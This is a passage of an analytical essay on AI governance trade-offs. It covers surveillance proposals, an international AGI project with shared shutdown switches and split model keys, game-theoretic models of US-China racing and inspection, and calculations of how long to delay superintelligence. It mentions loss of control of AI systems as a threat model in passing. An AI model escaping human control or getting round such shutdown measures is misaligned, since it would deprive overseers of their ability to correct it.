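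If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, Bostrom sees only two general remedies. Preventive policing would stop individuals before they acted, and global governance would stop states. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world income.

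Bostrom accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good. Governments could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He still thinks the risk might be worth taking, because some dangers could give only days of warning, and a careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

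In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt matters because the case for watching everyone depends on a weapon that requires nothing scarce. If a weapon does require something scarce, governments can watch that instead of everyone. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine.

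Because frontier AI needs scarce chips, a treaty halt can at first be enforced by inspecting data centres rather than citizens. But as training became cheaper, enforcement would gradually come to resemble mass surveillance. A halt might be compatible with a free society in its first decade but not in its third. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to say in advance which powers they would refuse to create, even if the halt then had to end.

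### Sharing the keys

Bostrom suggests limiting abuse by designing surveillance so that it works only when several independent parties agree, and so that officials see only the information they need. Some proposals for shared international AI projects apply the same idea to the models.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses the precedent of Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded to set up and own a global communications satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better precedent for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce.

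MacAskill works out a tentative design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work out to one or more AI companies and ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but agreed to stop such training would receive cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

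Members would have votes in proportion to their investment. The United States would have 52 per cent, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could veto any of these, because the other members together would have only 48 per cent. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision, since six of the nine founders must agree.

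The physical arrangements are meant to stop the United States from ignoring the vote. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could use switches to shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of each encrypted model, and nobody could unlock a model without two-thirds of the founders.

This would make it harder for one president to seize power than it would be in a national project. But Washington could still decide everything the rules did not class as major, and the other founders depend on it for their defence, so some might not dare to use their veto. Everyone outside the group would have little influence.

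Sharing control may also weaken protection against misuse. A commenter on a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multilateral project would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone might be enough reason to reject the idea. MacAskill acknowledges that involving more countries could make security harder. Splitting each model into parts held in different capitals helps, because a thief could not use one part alone, but researchers would still know how they trained the model.

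### Racing when both sides prefer restraint

China could join MacAskill's project, but not as a founder. It might therefore see the project as an American lead with more members, and race against it. Two rivals can end up racing even if both would prefer to hold back. Each cell in the table below scores the outcome for the United States first and China second. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

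| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. The same incentive to race exists whenever racing alone is better than mutual restraint and holding back alone is worse than racing together.

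Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a secret project with probability *p*, early enough for the other side to resume its own work, so that both end up with 1. Cheating on a rival that holds back is then worth

4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*,

which is less than 3 if *p* is above one-third. Neither side now wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply.

Each side still has to expect that. If the other side cheats, a country that holds back gets 1 when inspectors catch the cheat and 0 when they don't, so on average it gets *p*, while racing gives it 1. Let *c* be the chance that the other side complies. Holding back is the better choice when

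*c* > (1 − *p*) / 2*p*.

If inspections have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, a government must think its rival is more likely than not to comply. If the chance is 90 per cent, it needs only about 6 per cent confidence that its rival will comply. Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust that the United States and China lack.

The more victory is worth, the better the inspection must be. If winning alone were worth 11 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 80 per cent. A slowdown that lets companies stockpile chips may therefore need its best inspection in its last years.

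The game would also change if both governments thought the winner would probably lose control of its own system. Winning alone might then be worth only 2, and each government would hold back if it expected the other to, even without inspectors. If only one of them believed this, the other would still want to race.

The terms of an agreement matter as much as inspection. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the 1940s, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. One explanation for its failure, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Suppose an AI deal froze an American lead, so that the value of mutual restraint to China in the table was only 1. China would then gain no more from complying than from cheating, even with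 perfect inspection.

Narrowing the lead would make a deal fairer and give the weaker side less reason to strike first, but it could make loss of control more likely. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the model, investment in safety can also raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Parity is therefore safe only if something such as a verified limit also slows the race.

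### What a year's delay costs

Even if nobody cheats, a halt or slowdown could delay treatments that would save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that far more capable AI might be able to treat. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what is best for people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On these assumptions, launching it immediately would give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 per cent.

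That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The figure also compares building superintelligence with never building it, but even MIRI's treaty leaves open building it later. A more useful question for policy is whether to wait another year.

Let *P* be the chance of a universal catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence now, and *P*′ the chance if they launch it a year later. Let *h* be the chance of dying from something else during that year. For someone who mainly wants to live to see the benefits, waiting is worthwhile when

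(1 − *h*)(1 − *P*′) > 1 − *P*.

The table assumes that *P* is 20 per cent and shows how far, in percentage points, a year of safety work must lower *P* to justify the delay. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, *h* is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation during that year.

| Point of view | *h* | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| All future generations (invented figure) | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
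| Average person alive now, from current deaths | 0.76% | 0.6 points |
| Average person with a constant risk and 40 years left | 2.5% | 2.1 points |
| Someone very old or ill (invented figure) | 5% | 4.2 points |

Bostrom's basic model uses a constant risk of death, as in the third row. But most people alive now will die much later, and fewer than 1 per cent die in any one year, so a constant risk exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

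These differences greatly change how long people should wait. If research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. On the third row's figures, that isn't quite enough to justify any delay. On the second row's, people should wait about ten years, or a little less because those alive today would be growing older. On the first row's, they should wait about 29 years.

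The way AI is delayed can add risks. If a fragile agreement had a 2.5 per cent chance each year of collapsing into a catastrophe, a year's delay would have to reduce risk by 2.7 percentage points, instead of 0.6, to be worthwhile for an average person alive now. A badly designed pause could therefore do far more harm than postponing medical advances. The formula also assumes that the year produces some safety research, so a year in which companies stop training but nobody studies alignment would do harm with no benefit.

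In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is under ten years and may be very short. It is longer if the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily, or if people care less about the distant future. Under many assumptions he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A pause at that stage would let researchers study the system itself, but it would also come when a company or government had the most to gain from ending it early.

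Bostrom's conclusions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have angered some readers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the kind of accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems, and feared that people would quote it as support for going faster. The reply was that the calculation isolates one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible overall view. In 2003, Bostrom had shown that even very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

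Even those who favour a modest delay need to guard against excessive risk-taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that deploying AGI at a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. An ageing ruler or chief executive might therefore launch AGI much sooner than the public would want, so the power to end a pause should not belong to the person who would gain most from ending it.

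### Design problems and choices of value

Some of these conflicts arise from poor institutions, and a better arrangement can reduce both risks at once. Suppose one official controls a system for shutting down dangerous AI projects. There is a 20 per cent chance that the official would agree to abuse it, and a 90 per cent chance that the official would agree to use it in a real emergency. These figures are invented. If there were three such officials who decided independently, the approval rule would have these effects:

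| Rule | Chance of approving abuse | Chance of acting in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree, instead of relying on one, lowers both the risk of abuse and the risk that the system fails in an emergency, so people who fear terrorists and people who fear tyrants should both support it. Requiring all three to agree prevents nearly all abuse but makes the system fail in more than a quarter of emergencies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful abuse would be compared with failure in an emergency. These benefits depend on the officials being independent of one another, which three appointees of the same president would not be.

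Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that lower the risk of either loss of control or misuse without raising the other. They suggest reducing competitive races, requiring outside risk assessments before release, making developers liable for harm, and making suppliers of computing power check who their customers are. They expect such social measures to involve fewer trade-offs than technical ones. But they don't consider war or lock-in. A law that lets officials stop any training run might reduce both loss of control and misuse but also help a government entrench itself. Risk assessments and liability give officials much less power, so people who fear different catastrophes are more likely to agree on them.

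The conflict between preventing war and preventing loss of control is also largely a problem of how agreements are designed, as long as both governments would prefer mutual restraint. Better inspection and fairer terms can bring them closer to that outcome. Inspection could not change the mind of a government that preferred dominance to any shared arrangement.

Other conflicts remain even after the best engineering and legal work. If a measure lowered the risk of misuse from high to mid but raised the risk of lock-in from mid to high, the chance of avoiding both would stay at 63 per cent, using the invented numbers for the regimes. People should then reject the measure if they think a permanent dictatorship is worse than an epidemic that kills hundreds of millions, and accept it if they think the opposite. Deciding whom AI should obey when people disagree is a similar choice.

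Choosing how long to delay superintelligence is the clearest example of this trade-off. Research can improve the estimates of *P* and *h*, but a dying patient and someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept the same estimates and still prefer launch dates decades apart.
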